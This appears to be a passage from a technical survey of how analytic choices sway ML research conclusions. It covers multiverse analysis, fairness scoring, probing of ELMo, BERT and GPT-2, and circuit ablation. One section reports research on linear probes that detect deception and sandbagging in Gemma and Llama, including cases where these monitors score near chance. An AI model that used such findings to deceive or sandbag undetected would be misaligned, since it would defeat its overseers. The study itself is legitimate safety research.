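In the invented example, A's average lead is 2 points and the variance is 25. A's average lead is 6 points under lenient scoring and −2 under strict scoring. Each is 4 points from the overall average, so scoring contributes a variance of 16, or 64% of the total. The same calculation gives 16% for the number of examples and 4% for wording.

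The remaining 16% is an interaction, meaning the effect of one choice depends on another. Adding five examples raises A's average lead from 2 to 10 points under lenient scoring and leaves it at −2 under strict scoring. A choice's total effect is its main effect plus every interaction involving it, so the total is 80% for scoring and 32% for the number of examples. Total effects can add up to more than 100% because each interaction counts once for every choice involved.

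This decomposition concerns the margin. If the researcher instead codes each configuration as 1 when A wins and 0 when B wins, the scoring rule accounts for all of the variance. Both calculations are worth doing because the choice that moves the margin most may not be the one that changes the winner.

Simson and colleagues used variance decomposition on models that predict whether people on low incomes in the United States have public health insurance. Nine design choices gave 61,440 combinations. Their measure of unfairness compared racial groups on two rates: how often a model correctly identifies people who have coverage, and how often it wrongly predicts coverage for people who don't. The score is the larger of the two gaps between groups and ranges from 0 (equal treatment) to 1.

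Whether the training and test sets had the same proportions of certain groups accounted for 37.5% of the variance, more than the type of model did. The interaction of that choice with the cut-off for turning a predicted score into a decision accounted for another 31.3%, and the cut-off alone for 8.1%. An analysis that varied one choice at a time would have missed the interaction.

### One model, many fairness scores

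Simson and colleagues then kept the trained models and their predictions fixed and varied the evaluation. They could compare the largest racial group with everyone else or compare every pair of groups, keep or exclude certain groups, and test on any of seven populations, such as everyone, only US citizens or only residents of Los Angeles. These choices gave 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways to score a model.

For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. One model, chosen because its variation was typical, scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and 0, the best possible score, under another. Deliberately using this freedom to choose an evaluation has been called "fairness hacking".

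The result shows that a company could make a discriminating model look fair without changing it, but not that careful evaluators would disagree by 0.9. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage excluding groups, so not all 28 evaluations are defensible. Some of the spread is probably also random variation. The smallest group makes up about 0.01% of the data, and if a test set contains only two covered people from a group, the model's rate of identifying them can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The score is the largest gap between any two groups, which makes it especially sensitive to such small numbers.

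### Search spaces too large to run in full

Running every configuration is often impractical. A small random sample can still identify the few choices that matter, but it can't reliably rank the rest. When Simson and colleagues repeated their variance decomposition on random samples of 1% of the grid, about 614 models, the results correlated at 0.996 on average with those from the full grid. The rank order of the effects correlated at only 0.53, because most effects were tiny.

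A grid also can't cover a continuous setting such as the learning rate. Bell and colleagues handle this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at an untried setting from the results at similar settings and attaches an uncertainty to the prediction. They run an initial spread of configurations, fit the model, and choose the next configuration $x^*$ to reduce the total remaining uncertainty as much as possible:

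$$x^* = \arg\min_x \int \sigma^2(p \mid X \cup \{x\})\,dp$$

Here $X$ is the set of configurations already run, $\sigma^2$ is the uncertainty at point $p$, and the integral covers the whole search space. The procedure then refits the model and repeats. Ordinary tuning concentrates on the region with the best scores, whereas this procedure also reduces uncertainty in poor regions, which is necessary for finding where a claim fails.

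Their first case study is about optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Earlier work had reported that a simple optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, beat adaptive ones such as Adam, which scale the step for each weight separately. Two replications then removed SGD's advantage by also tuning $\epsilon$, a small constant in Adam that researchers usually leave unchanged. Bell and colleagues trained an image classifier with both optimisers while varying the learning rate and $\epsilon$.

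SGD outperformed Adam across a wide middle range of learning rates. Adam did better below about 0.001 and, with less certainty, at the highest rates. The learning rate had a main effect of 0.99, so it explained nearly all the variation in the gap between the optimisers, and $\epsilon$ explained almost none.

This reversal is limited because each comparison gave both optimisers the same learning rate. In practice, people tune the rate for each optimiser, since a rate that suits one may not suit the other. Bell and colleagues say that the choice of optimiser may make little difference once the learning rate is appropriate. Their result is a good reason to distrust a comparison at a single shared learning rate, but it is weaker evidence about which optimiser is better after tuning.

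In the second case study, Bell and colleagues examined whether training with large batches (many examples per weight update) makes models perform worse on new data. Published findings on this "generalization gap" conflicted. They varied the batch size, learning rate, dataset and model architecture. Of the 224 trials, nine failed to converge, and they discarded another 115 because the model had not reached 99% accuracy on its training data.

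On two of the three datasets, with all three architectures, increasing the batch size did not lower test accuracy as long as the learning rate rose with it. The main effects of learning rate and batch size were only 0.03 and 0.02, but their total effects were 0.19 and 0.15, which is consistent with the two mattering mainly in combination. Bell and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent evidence of a gap after accounting for learning rate.

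The statistical evidence for the interaction is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The test compared a model with an interaction to one without, and the data favoured the interaction by odds of only about 1.7 to 1, or 2.9 to 1 without the third dataset. On that dataset, no model that met the training threshold classified more than 1% of the test images correctly. The finding therefore depends on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two closely related sets of small images. The experiments took 1,138 GPU hours in total and cost roughly $775, so the price need not deter a typical research group.

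### Why configurations are not an independent sample

A significance test that treats configurations as independent coin tosses is wrong because the researcher chose the configurations instead of drawing them at random from a population, and because they share data and code. For example, if A wins nine of ten configurations, this test would make A's record look significant, since a fair coin gives nine or more heads in ten tosses with a probability of about 0.01.

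The shares in a grid also depend on how finely the researcher divides the options. Suppose B won only the tenth setting, and the researcher adds ten slight rewordings of its prompt, all of which B wins too. B now has 11 wins out of 20, which changes the most common conclusion and raises the flip rate from 0.2 to 0.52, even though the rewordings add little information.

For the same reason, the most frequent result isn't necessarily the most likely to be right. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman discuss this "illusion of probability" in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, taking the term from a survey of ways to display multiverse results. The survey recommends treating any result that occurs even once as a possible answer, provided the configuration behind it is justified. Rohrer and colleagues agree, but find this unattractive in practice because readers and authors want to know which answer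 to believe.

Researchers can still run a valid test on the whole set of configurations. Simonsohn and colleagues compare the observed curve with the curves expected if the effect were zero in every configuration, using statistics such as the median estimate or the share of significant results. For two language models, a researcher could randomly swap the labels A and B on each test question, keep the swap the same in all configurations, and recalculate A's lead over B in each one. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often one model would win in nine of ten configurations by chance. Because the swaps preserve the correlation between configurations, the test doesn't count ten similar prompts as ten independent experiments. A significant result would only rule out the hypothesis that the two models are interchangeable in every configuration.

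### When the options are not equivalent

The main objection to multiverse analysis is that poor or irrelevant options can bury a correct result. Del Giudice and Gangestad point out that if a study has five choices with two options each, and one option is always better, only one of the 32 configurations (3%) gets every choice right. With three options each, the share falls to one in 243 (0.4%), so in both cases a median over all configurations mostly describes bad analyses.

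They demonstrate this by simulating their imaginary study of inflammation and depression with 300 people and a true direct effect of 0.20. Nineteen ways to measure inflammation from four biomarkers, 16 sets of variables to adjust for, and four rules for outliers gave 1,216 configurations. The estimates ranged from −0.16 to 0.25, and 27% were significant. The median was 0.01, so someone who trusted it would conclude that inflammation has no effect.

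Much of the distortion came from adjusting for fatigue, which both inflammation and depression cause in this simulation. Half of the 16 sets of variables included it. One can calculate the size of the distortion from the correlations that Del Giudice and Gangestad print for their data. If one combines the three better biomarkers and adjusts for age and pain, the estimate is about 0.12, and it falls to about −0.04 if one also adjusts for fatigue. The estimate of 0.12 is below 0.20 at least partly because the biomarkers measure inflammation imperfectly.

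Del Giudice and Gangestad sort choices into types according to three ways that options can fail to be equivalent. One option may measure the concept better than another. For example, they estimate that a single item from a 25-item questionnaire has a reliability of 0.14, compared with 0.80 for the whole questionnaire. The options may estimate different effects, which makes the choice between them a different-question choice. Or one option may be much less precise, for example because it discards most of the sample.

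| Type | What the researcher has reason to believe | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| E (equivalent) | The options measure the same effect about equally well | Put them in one multiverse |
| N (not equivalent) | Some options are worse, or they estimate different effects | Drop the worse ones and analyse different effects separately |
| U (uncertain) | The options may differ, but it is unclear how or which is better | Explore them separately |

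Applying these rules to the simulation removes about 99% of the original configurations and leaves two multiverses of six configurations each, one for each view of what causes fatigue. Pooling ablation methods in a multiverse analysis of a circuit raises the same problem, because zero and mean ablation may measure different quantities.

### Weighting the options

A researcher who is unsure about an option could give it less weight instead of dropping it. Let $w_j$ be the weight of configuration $j$, with all weights adding to 1, and let $W_c$ be the total weight of the configurations that give conclusion $c$. The modal share becomes the largest $W_c$, and a natural extension of the flip rate is

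$$F_w = \frac{1 - \sum_c W_c^2}{1 - \sum_j w_j^2}$$

The flip rate is the probability that two weighted draws give different conclusions, divided by the probability that they pick different configurations. With ten equal weights and nine wins for A, this gives 0.18/0.9 = 0.2, as before. If half of all researchers in the field use the one configuration in which B wins, and the weights reflect this, that configuration has a weight of 0.5. The modal share then drops to 0.5, and the flip rate rises to 0.69.

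Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Weighting by use estimates how often two published studies would disagree. For an unknown-answer choice, the weights could be the probabilities that each option is right, if someone can justify them. For a different-question choice, the weights can only express how much someone cares about each question, and readers will differ on that. Even equal weights favour whichever option the researcher has split into the most variants. It seems best to always report the unweighted counts, and to add a weighted figure only if the researcher fixed the weights before seeing the results.

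### Replies to the objection

Few people would defend including plainly worse options, but they disagree about who decides which options those are. Rohrer and colleagues accept that the types make sense in theory, but they expect researchers to be uncertain about most choices in practice, and splitting a multiverse at every uncertain choice soon produces more analyses than a reader can follow. They also warn that researchers who haven't committed to a plan may judge options to be equivalent when this suits their result. Del Giudice and Gangestad answer that researchers must justify each classification with evidence or theory, so that critics can inspect the reasons as well as the options.

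Researchers may still disagree about methodological choices after giving their reasons. Rohrer and colleagues describe a dispute over whether digital technology harms adolescents' well-being. One team ran a specification curve analysis on three datasets and found only a small association. Another team disagreed with some of the first team's decisions, ran its own analysis on the same datasets, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls. Part of this disagreement is about which question to ask, and adding more configurations to either analysis wouldn't resolve that part.

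The right set of options also depends on the purpose. Short and colleagues recommend a strict set of equivalent options for testing whether one particular effect is robust, and a broader set for investigating why published studies fail to replicate. The broader set should include commonly used but inferior options because they may explain the failures. Bell and colleagues argue that declaring the dimensions and limits of a search is more principled than picking single points, and that later researchers can extend the search if they think something is missing.

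The objection is strongest against summary numbers. In the simulation, the median concealed the effect, but the specification curve showed that estimates tended to be negative with fatigue and positive without it. Del Giudice and Gangestad agree that most investigators would notice this. A flip rate can mislead in the same way as a median. In the invented example with eight configurations, A and B each win four, and the flip rate is 0.57. If strict and lenient scoring address different questions, the researcher should calculate a separate flip rate for each. B wins every comparison under strict scoring and A wins every one under lenient scoring, so both rates are zero.

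## Probe settings and comparisons between representations

Researchers often use probes to compare representations, for example to find out which layer of a model holds the most information about grammar. Which layer ranks first can depend on the choice of probe and on how the probe is scored.

### How a probe works

To train a probe for parts of speech, a researcher runs sentences through a trained model and saves the activations for each word at one layer. Each word is labeled as a noun, a verb and so on. The researcher trains a classifier to predict these labels from the activations, leaving the model unchanged, and then measures the classifier's accuracy on new sentences. A linear probe, the simplest common kind, scores each label with a weighted sum of the activations. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds one or more hidden layers between the activations and the scores, and can learn more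 complicated rules.

A probe's score depends on the probe and the data used to train it, as well as on the model and the model's own training data (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). Researchers who compare layers usually want to learn about the model alone.

A probe's high accuracy at identifying nouns has two possible explanations. The activations might mark nouns so clearly that almost any classifier could find them. Or they might only identify the word, and the probe has learned from its own training data that "river" is a noun. In the second case, a list of words would have served nearly as well as the model. A powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that preserves the whole input, so high accuracy doesn't show which explanation is correct.

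### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed telling them apart by giving the probe a second task that it can learn only by memorising. They used the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English sentences with 45 part-of-speech tags. For each distinct word, they drew one tag at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones, and gave the word that tag wherever it appeared. For example, "river" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence, and "quickly" as a plural noun.

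These random tags have nothing to do with grammar or context. To predict them, the probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag, and it can only guess at words that were missing from its training data. Hewitt and Liang then defined

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}$$

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" compares probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that newer models have since replaced. ELMo starts with a vector for each word and revises it in two layers, using the surrounding words. On layer 1, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% of the random tags right, for a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP gained 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random tags, which a probe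 can only memorise, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes.

The usual way to restrain a probe was dropout, which randomly switches off some of its units during training. It didn't help here (selectivity was 4.1). Cutting the MLP to ten hidden units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points.

The two probes also made different mistakes. The MLP often labelled "Systems" in a company name like "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined two clues, the final "s" and the signs of a name, into a distinction that ELMo itself may not encode.

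### The reversal between two layers of ELMo

Several earlier studies found that layer 1 of ELMo was better than layer 2 for part-of-speech tagging. Hewitt and Liang also found that layer 1 had higher accuracy, but they found that layer 2 had higher selectivity. The accuracies on random tags below are calculated from their other figures.

| Probe and measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, real tags | 97.2 | 96.6 |
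| Linear, random tags | 71.2 | 65.2 |
| Linear, selectivity | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| MLP, real tags | 97.3 | 97.0 |
| MLP, random tags | 92.8 | 88.2 |
| MLP, selectivity | 4.5 | 8.8 |

Their explanation is that layer 1 is closer to the original word vectors, which makes it easier for a probe to recognise each word. This helps with both the random tags and the real ones, because many words nearly always have the same part of speech. Layer 1 may therefore give higher accuracy without representing grammar any better.

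The reversal doesn't show that layer 2 represents grammar better, though. With the linear probe, layer 1 leads by 0.6 points on real tags and by 6.0 on the control task's random tags. Layer 2's 5.4-point advantage in selectivity is the difference between those leads, so it comes from layer 2's lower accuracy on the control task. In principle, a layer could become more selective just by making words harder to recognise. Hewitt and Liang offer their account as an alternative hypothesis and leave open which layer is better.

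Their comparison with an untrained network is stronger evidence that selectivity adds something. They passed ELMo's word vectors through a network with random weights. A linear probe on the result reached 96.3% accuracy, almost as much as on layer 2, so accuracy alone gives little sign that layer 2 had learned anything about parts of speech. The probe on the untrained network also memorised 75.7% of the random tags, against 65.2% on layer 2. The probe on layer 2 had less access to word identity and still predicted parts of speech as well, so it was probably using something that ELMo had learned about context.

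Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to predict which other word in the sentence each word depends on. They write that layer 2 was more selective with every probe on both tasks, but they report that the simpler probe had a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2 on this second task.

The choice between accuracy and selectivity depends mostly on the question being asked. Someone building a tagger on top of ELMo wants the most accurate layer, while someone studying what ELMo learned from context needs to know how much of a probe's accuracy could come from word identity.

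### Which probe to use

By 2020 researchers had proposed several other ways to choose or score a probe. The table gives the question each one answers and its result for ELMo on part-of-speech tags.

| Approach | Question | Better ELMo layer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | How well can a linear classifier read the property? | Layer 1 (97.2% against 96.6%) |
| Most complex probe | How much information about the property is there in any form? | A tie, in theory |
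| Description length | How many bits does it take to send the labels, counting the cost of learning the probe? | Layer 1 (85 against 103 kilobits) |
| Accuracy-complexity frontier | How accurate can a probe be at each level of complexity? | Not tested |

Supporters of simple probes want to find information that is easy to extract, and worry that a complex probe will find features the model never uses. The main objection is that training doesn't require a model to store information in a form that a linear classifier can extract. A linear probe doesn't show what the model uses either. Belinkov describes experiments in which probes could extract a property from models even though it was useless for the task those models had learned.

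The case for the most complex probe comes from an earlier paper led by Pimentel, which treats probing as estimating mutual information. Let $Z$ be the tag and $R$ the representation. Their mutual information is

$$I(Z;R) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid R)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the tag in bits and $H(Z \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $R$ is known. A probe's expected loss in bits is never below $H(Z \mid R)$, so $H(Z)$ minus that loss is never above the true mutual information. A better probe brings the estimate closer to the truth, and limiting the probe only makes the estimate worse.

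This argument is sound, but it makes the measure nearly useless for comparing layers. The same paper showed that, under a weak assumption, any representation of words in context holds as much information about a linguistic task as the sentence itself. Both ELMo layers would tie, as would the layers of almost any other model. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, accept that the question is pointless in this form because the answer is already known.

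#### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count the effort of learning a probe as well as its final accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations for every word, but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a small block of tags without any compression. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the tags. The total length is

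$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible tags, $t_1, \dots, t_S$ are the points where the blocks end, $x$ and $y$ are the activations and tags, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. A tag takes one bit to encode if the probe gives it a probability of 50%, and about 0.014 bits if the probe gives it 99%. The code is short when the probe learns from few examples. If the probe can only memorise words one at a time, the tags continue to need many bits for much longer.

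Voita and Titov also used a second code, which charges for the probe's weights directly:

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\beta}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{p_w(y_j \mid x_j)}\right]$$

The distribution $\alpha$ describes the weights $w$ that Alice and Bob expect before training, and $\beta$ describes the weights after training. The first term, the KL divergence, grows as $\beta$ moves away from $\alpha$, so complicated probes require a longer code.

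Both codes favour layer 1, which takes 96 kilobits against layer 2's 115 with the block-by-block code and 85 against 103 with the other. Code length was also more stable than accuracy. With an MLP that had two hidden layers, layer 1 was more accurate with one random seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and layer 2 with another (97.48% against 97.38%), while the code lengths stayed well apart. These accuracy differences are only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, so the instability doesn't undermine the linear probe's 0.6-point gap.

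Whether ELMo's layer 1 or layer 2 ranks higher depends on whether the researcher subtracts a control task, and replacing accuracy with description length doesn't settle that choice. Description length for the real tags alone favors layer 1, as accuracy does. But Voita and Titov also measured the code for random tags, which took 470 kilobits on layer 1 and 612 on layer 2. Subtracting the code for the real tags leaves 385 and 509 kilobits, and this difference favors layer 2, as selectivity does. The block-by-block code gives the same order.

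Pimentel and colleagues also object that the second code depends on $\alpha$. A researcher can choose $\alpha$ to make a favoured probe appear to have a short description.

#### The accuracy-complexity frontier

One proposal is to train many probes of different complexity on each representation and plot their accuracy against complexity. A probe is on a representation's frontier if no other probe of that representation is both simpler and more accurate. If one representation has the higher frontier throughout, it gives better accuracy at every level of complexity. If the frontiers cross, researchers can report where they cross and make the claim about which representation is better conditional on probe complexity.

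Pimentel and colleagues use the frontier to show the problem with preferring probes only for their simplicity. They compared BERT, an influential language model from 2018, with one-hot vectors, which identify the word and nothing else. With the simplest linear probes, the one-hot vectors did better than BERT at part-of-speech labelling in all five languages tested. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, both one-hot vectors and fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, beat BERT at every level of probe complexity. It would be absurd to conclude from these results that one-hot vectors contain more grammatical information than BERT.

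The researchers mostly blame the task. Looking words up in a dictionary made from the training data labelled 86% of the English words correctly. They switched to dependency parsing, which requires working out the structure of a whole sentence, and summarised each frontier by the area under it. In English, BERT scored 0.57, fastText 0.40 and one-hot vectors 0.32. BERT also beat fastText in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi BERT scored 0.25 and fastText 0.27.

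A frontier removes the need to pick one probe size, but researchers still have to decide how to measure size. Pimentel and colleagues tried several measures, including the rank of a linear probe's weight matrix and how well a probe can memorise shuffled labels, and they acknowledge that this choice affects the findings. The size of the representations matters too. In *Does My Representation Capture X?*, Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021) warn that shorter vectors may reach their best accuracy with simpler probes and so look better than they are. They find a comparison more convincing when it holds across a range of probe complexities, which is a sensible standard when researchers can't justify choosing a single probe.

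### Two checks that disagree

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that two ways of checking how much a probe learns on its own can lead to opposite conclusions about which probe learns least. Such checks therefore may not settle which probe to use.

They rewrote each labelling problem as text and had GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, predict the label, instead of training a separate classifier to do it. They trained only a prefix, a series of vectors placed before the text to steer the model towards the task. They compared this method with an MLP and a linear probe using two checks. One was selectivity, and the other was to reset GPT-2's weights to random values and train each probe again. A good probe should do badly on a random network, because the network has learned no grammar.

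| Probe | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Selectivity | Random GPT-2, real tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 |

Prompting ranks worst of the three methods by selectivity. It ranks best by the random-network check, since always guessing the most common tag would already score 12.58%. The linear probe ranks above the MLP on both checks, so the two rankings differ only in the position of prompting.

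Li and colleagues traced the conflict to an assumption behind control tasks, that accuracy on random tags reflects only the probe. When they repeated the control task on the random network, accuracy fell from 74.48% to 7.66% for prompting and from 69.58% to 45.71% for the MLP. The probes and the random tags were unchanged, so the representation must have caused the drop. ELMo shows a smaller effect of the same kind, with one linear probe scoring six points higher on random tags from layer 1 than from layer 2.

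The random-network check is also hard to interpret. Prompting works through GPT-2's own layers, so randomizing the weights damages the probe along with the representation. The score of 13.14% may mean that prompting learns little by itself, or only that it can't work through a damaged network. Li and colleagues suggest an explanation of the second kind and say it needs more study. For now, a claim that one probe is more selective than another depends on the check used, so a report should name that check.

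### Flaws in the test data

Researchers had already faced a wider puzzle, because probes on random networks often did nearly as well as probes on trained models. In one of Voita and Titov's experiments, for example, a probe scored 97.8% on part-of-speech tags with trained ELMo and 95.7% with a randomised version. Much of the field blamed the probes and designed new ones.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets and found that many test items also appeared in the training data, often with the same label. On the Penn Treebank, memorizing the training items was enough to label 97% of the test items.

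They removed the items that this method could solve and tested the probes on the rest. An MLP probe on BERT fell from about 97% to 84%, while one on a randomised BERT fell from about 83% to 49%, so the gap grew from 14 points to 35. On most of the datasets, ordinary linear and MLP probes now clearly separated trained models from random ones.

This partly settles whether to filter the data. A researcher who wants to know whether a model encodes grammatical context shouldn't test it mainly on words that a lookup can label, so using the unfiltered data for that purpose is now closer to a mistake than to a defensible option.

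The result also weakens one argument for description length. Ray Choudhury and Kalra point out that for a simple probe with $p$ parameters and a large number of examples $n$, the probe's own description length is roughly $\frac{p}{2}\log n$. This length is the same for the trained and random networks, so it does little to distinguish them. They say they don't mean this as a general criticism of the method.

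Some of the puzzle remains after filtering. A linear probe predicting whether two words in the Penn Treebank depend on each other still scored 64.45% on BERT and 63.14% on the random version. On a small dataset about pronouns, the random version scored slightly higher. Filtering also changes what the test measures. The filtered Penn Treebank test keeps only about 3% of the original items, so its results describe unseen or ambiguous words rather than typical text.

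### Deception probes

More recently, in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 linear probes to detect deception in Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google.

Each training example combines a factual statement with a system prompt, an instruction that the model receives before anything else. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers feed in the same statement as the model's response to both prompts, and train the probe to identify from the activations which prompt came first. They leave out the last few tokens (words or pieces of words) so that the probe can't rely on whether the statement is true. They then test the probe on honest and deceptive responses that the model wrote itself.

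They scored probes by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive response a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows how much of the variance in AUC each choice explained, both in the original experiment and in a repeat on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
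| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Facts in the training data | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Which tokens to use | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The wording of the system prompts therefore mattered far more than the settings that probing papers have usually debated. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had earlier introduced the honest-or-deceptive-person prompts and reported AUCs above 0.96 on tests that included sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Natarajan and colleagues used the same prompts with a different model and got an AUC of 0.518 on a sandbagging dataset, barely above chance.

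These shares depend on which options the researchers included. They wrote 57 pairs of prompts, ranging from white lies to forgery, but tried only three layers and five ways of selecting tokens. The choice of layer might account for a larger share if the search included the earliest layers. The table is therefore good evidence that papers need to report their prompts, but much weaker evidence that they can omit the layer.

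Prompts can explain a large share of the variance without reversing any comparison between layers, as they would if a better prompt raised the AUC by 0.2 at every layer. A reversal requires an interaction between layer and prompt. For Gemma, the four choices left 23.6% of the variance unexplained, and that remainder includes any such interaction, together with noise. Someone comparing layers should therefore repeat the comparison with several prompts, because a table of main effects can't show whether the result depends on the prompt.

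#### One probe for everything, or one for each kind of deception

Natarajan and colleagues next asked whether one good prompt would work for all kinds of deception. They kept the layer and the other settings fixed and tested probes on ten datasets.

| Probe | Mean AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 0.689 | |
| One probe for all ten datasets | 0.721 | +0.032 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 | +0.108 |

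The gain of 0.032 is a fair estimate of what a user could expect on similar data, because Natarajan and colleagues chose that probe using separate validation examples. They got the gain of 0.108 by running every probe on each dataset and keeping the best score, which a user can't do without already knowing which responses are deceptive. They label the 0.108 gain a "post-hoc oracle" result and a performance ceiling.

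Picking the best probe from the test results gives a ceiling, because no rule for choosing among these probes in advance could beat it. The resulting score also includes some luck, since it is the highest of several noisy scores. If all 16 probes aimed at particular kinds of deception had a true AUC of 0.7 and independent errors, picking the best on the smallest dataset, which has 54 responses, would add about 0.13 on average. The real probes are correlated, so the true bias is smaller, but it could still be a noticeable part of the gain on that dataset.

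Luck can't explain all of the difference in scores between prompts. On a dataset of about 200 responses in which the model was under pressure to lie about known facts, the original prompts scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing, while prompts about giving convenient answers scored 0.697. The same calculation gives a bias of only about 0.06 for a dataset of that size.

The ceiling applies only to this set of probes. When the researchers trained a probe directly on examples from each dataset, it reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The information was in the activations, but it was hard to find without labelled examples of the right kind of deception.

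Two further experiments tested whether the matching could work in advance. In one, the researchers chose the best probe on half of each dataset and ranked all the probes on the other half. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, against 6.25% by chance, which shows that the matches are partly real. However, the paper reports only ranks for the second half, not the gain in AUC, which would have been the natural replacement for 0.108. The method still needs labelled examples from the dataset.

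In the other experiment, they generated new test data for each of 16 kinds of deception and used the probe written for that kind. The matching probe beat the original prompts in 12 cases and was among the top three probes in eight, when three would be expected by chance. The paper says these results "confirm" that the ceiling is achievable in advance, but its abstract says only that they "suggest" this, and its limitations section calls the effect uneven. The cautious wording fits the evidence better, since artificial examples of a named kind of deception are probably easier to match than real ones.

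## Ablation settings and claims about circuits

Researchers who claim to have found a circuit usually test it by ablating the rest of the model and checking whether the behaviour persists. The circuit's score on this test depends heavily on the ablation method, and changing the method can even change which circuit is correct.

### How researchers test a circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model is in GPT-2 small and completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the indirect object, "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour by hand to a set of attention heads and the connections between them.

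A circuit is faithful to the extent that it reproduces what the full model does on the task. Wang and colleagues measured this with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words. Let $\Delta_{\text{model}}$ be the full model's logit for the right name minus its logit for the wrong one, and let $\Delta_{\text{circuit}}$ be the same difference after ablating everything outside the circuit. The logit difference recovered, as a percentage, is

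$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{\Delta_{\text{circuit}}}{\Delta_{\text{model}}}$$

If the full model scores "Mary" 4 points above "John" and the circuit alone scores it 3 points above, the circuit recovers 75% of the difference. A negative percentage means the circuit scores the wrong name higher. A percentage above 100% is also a bad sign, because the circuit should match the model's difference, not exceed it.

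Miller and colleagues list six choices that a researcher has to make before computing this number.

| Choice | Main options | Original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Units of the circuit | Layers, attention heads, neurons, learned features | Attention heads |
| What to ablate | A component's whole output (a node), one connection between two components (an edge), or a full path from input to output | Nodes |
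| Replacement value | Zero, noise, the mean, or the value on another prompt | Mean |
| Token positions | All of them, or only those outside the circuit's stated positions | Outside the stated positions |
| Direction | Remove the signal from a normal prompt, or restore it in a corrupted one | Remove |
| Set | The circuit, or everything else | Everything else |

Using the value from another prompt is called resample ablation or activation patching. The other prompt is usually a corrupted version of the first. For IOI, it is the same sentence with three unrelated names, so no name is the right answer.

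The last two choices determine what a good circuit should do. If researchers start with a normal prompt and ablate everything outside the circuit, the model should still answer correctly. If they start with a corrupted prompt and restore only the circuit's activations, the model should recover the correct answer. The restoration test is more lenient in one respect, because the restored signal can also travel along connections that aren't in the circuit.

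### One circuit, many scores

The IOI circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference in the original test. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of nodes, the score rose substantially. It fell when they used resample ablation instead of mean ablation, and again when they ablated at every token position. Across combinations of these choices, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. Ablating edges at specific positions most closely matches Wang and colleagues' claim, and the median score in that test was well over 100%.

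The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after converting to percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Averaging first gives 2 out of 2.5, or 80%. Taking percentages first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Miller and colleagues found a difference in the same direction on the real circuit. Some prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, as can happen when the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits, which makes the denominator close to zero. This is a good reason to average first, but doing so hides how much the circuit's performance varies between prompts.

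Some of the six choices have a right answer for a given claim. Miller and colleagues say that researchers should test a circuit described as a set of edges by ablating edges, and should test a circuit with stated token positions at those positions. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared keeping only the selected edges with keeping every outgoing edge of any component that had at least one selected edge. On the largest model they studied, the second, looser test raised the accuracy of one set of edges by 85 percentage points. If the claim is about particular edges, the looser test is closer to a mistake than to a defensible option.

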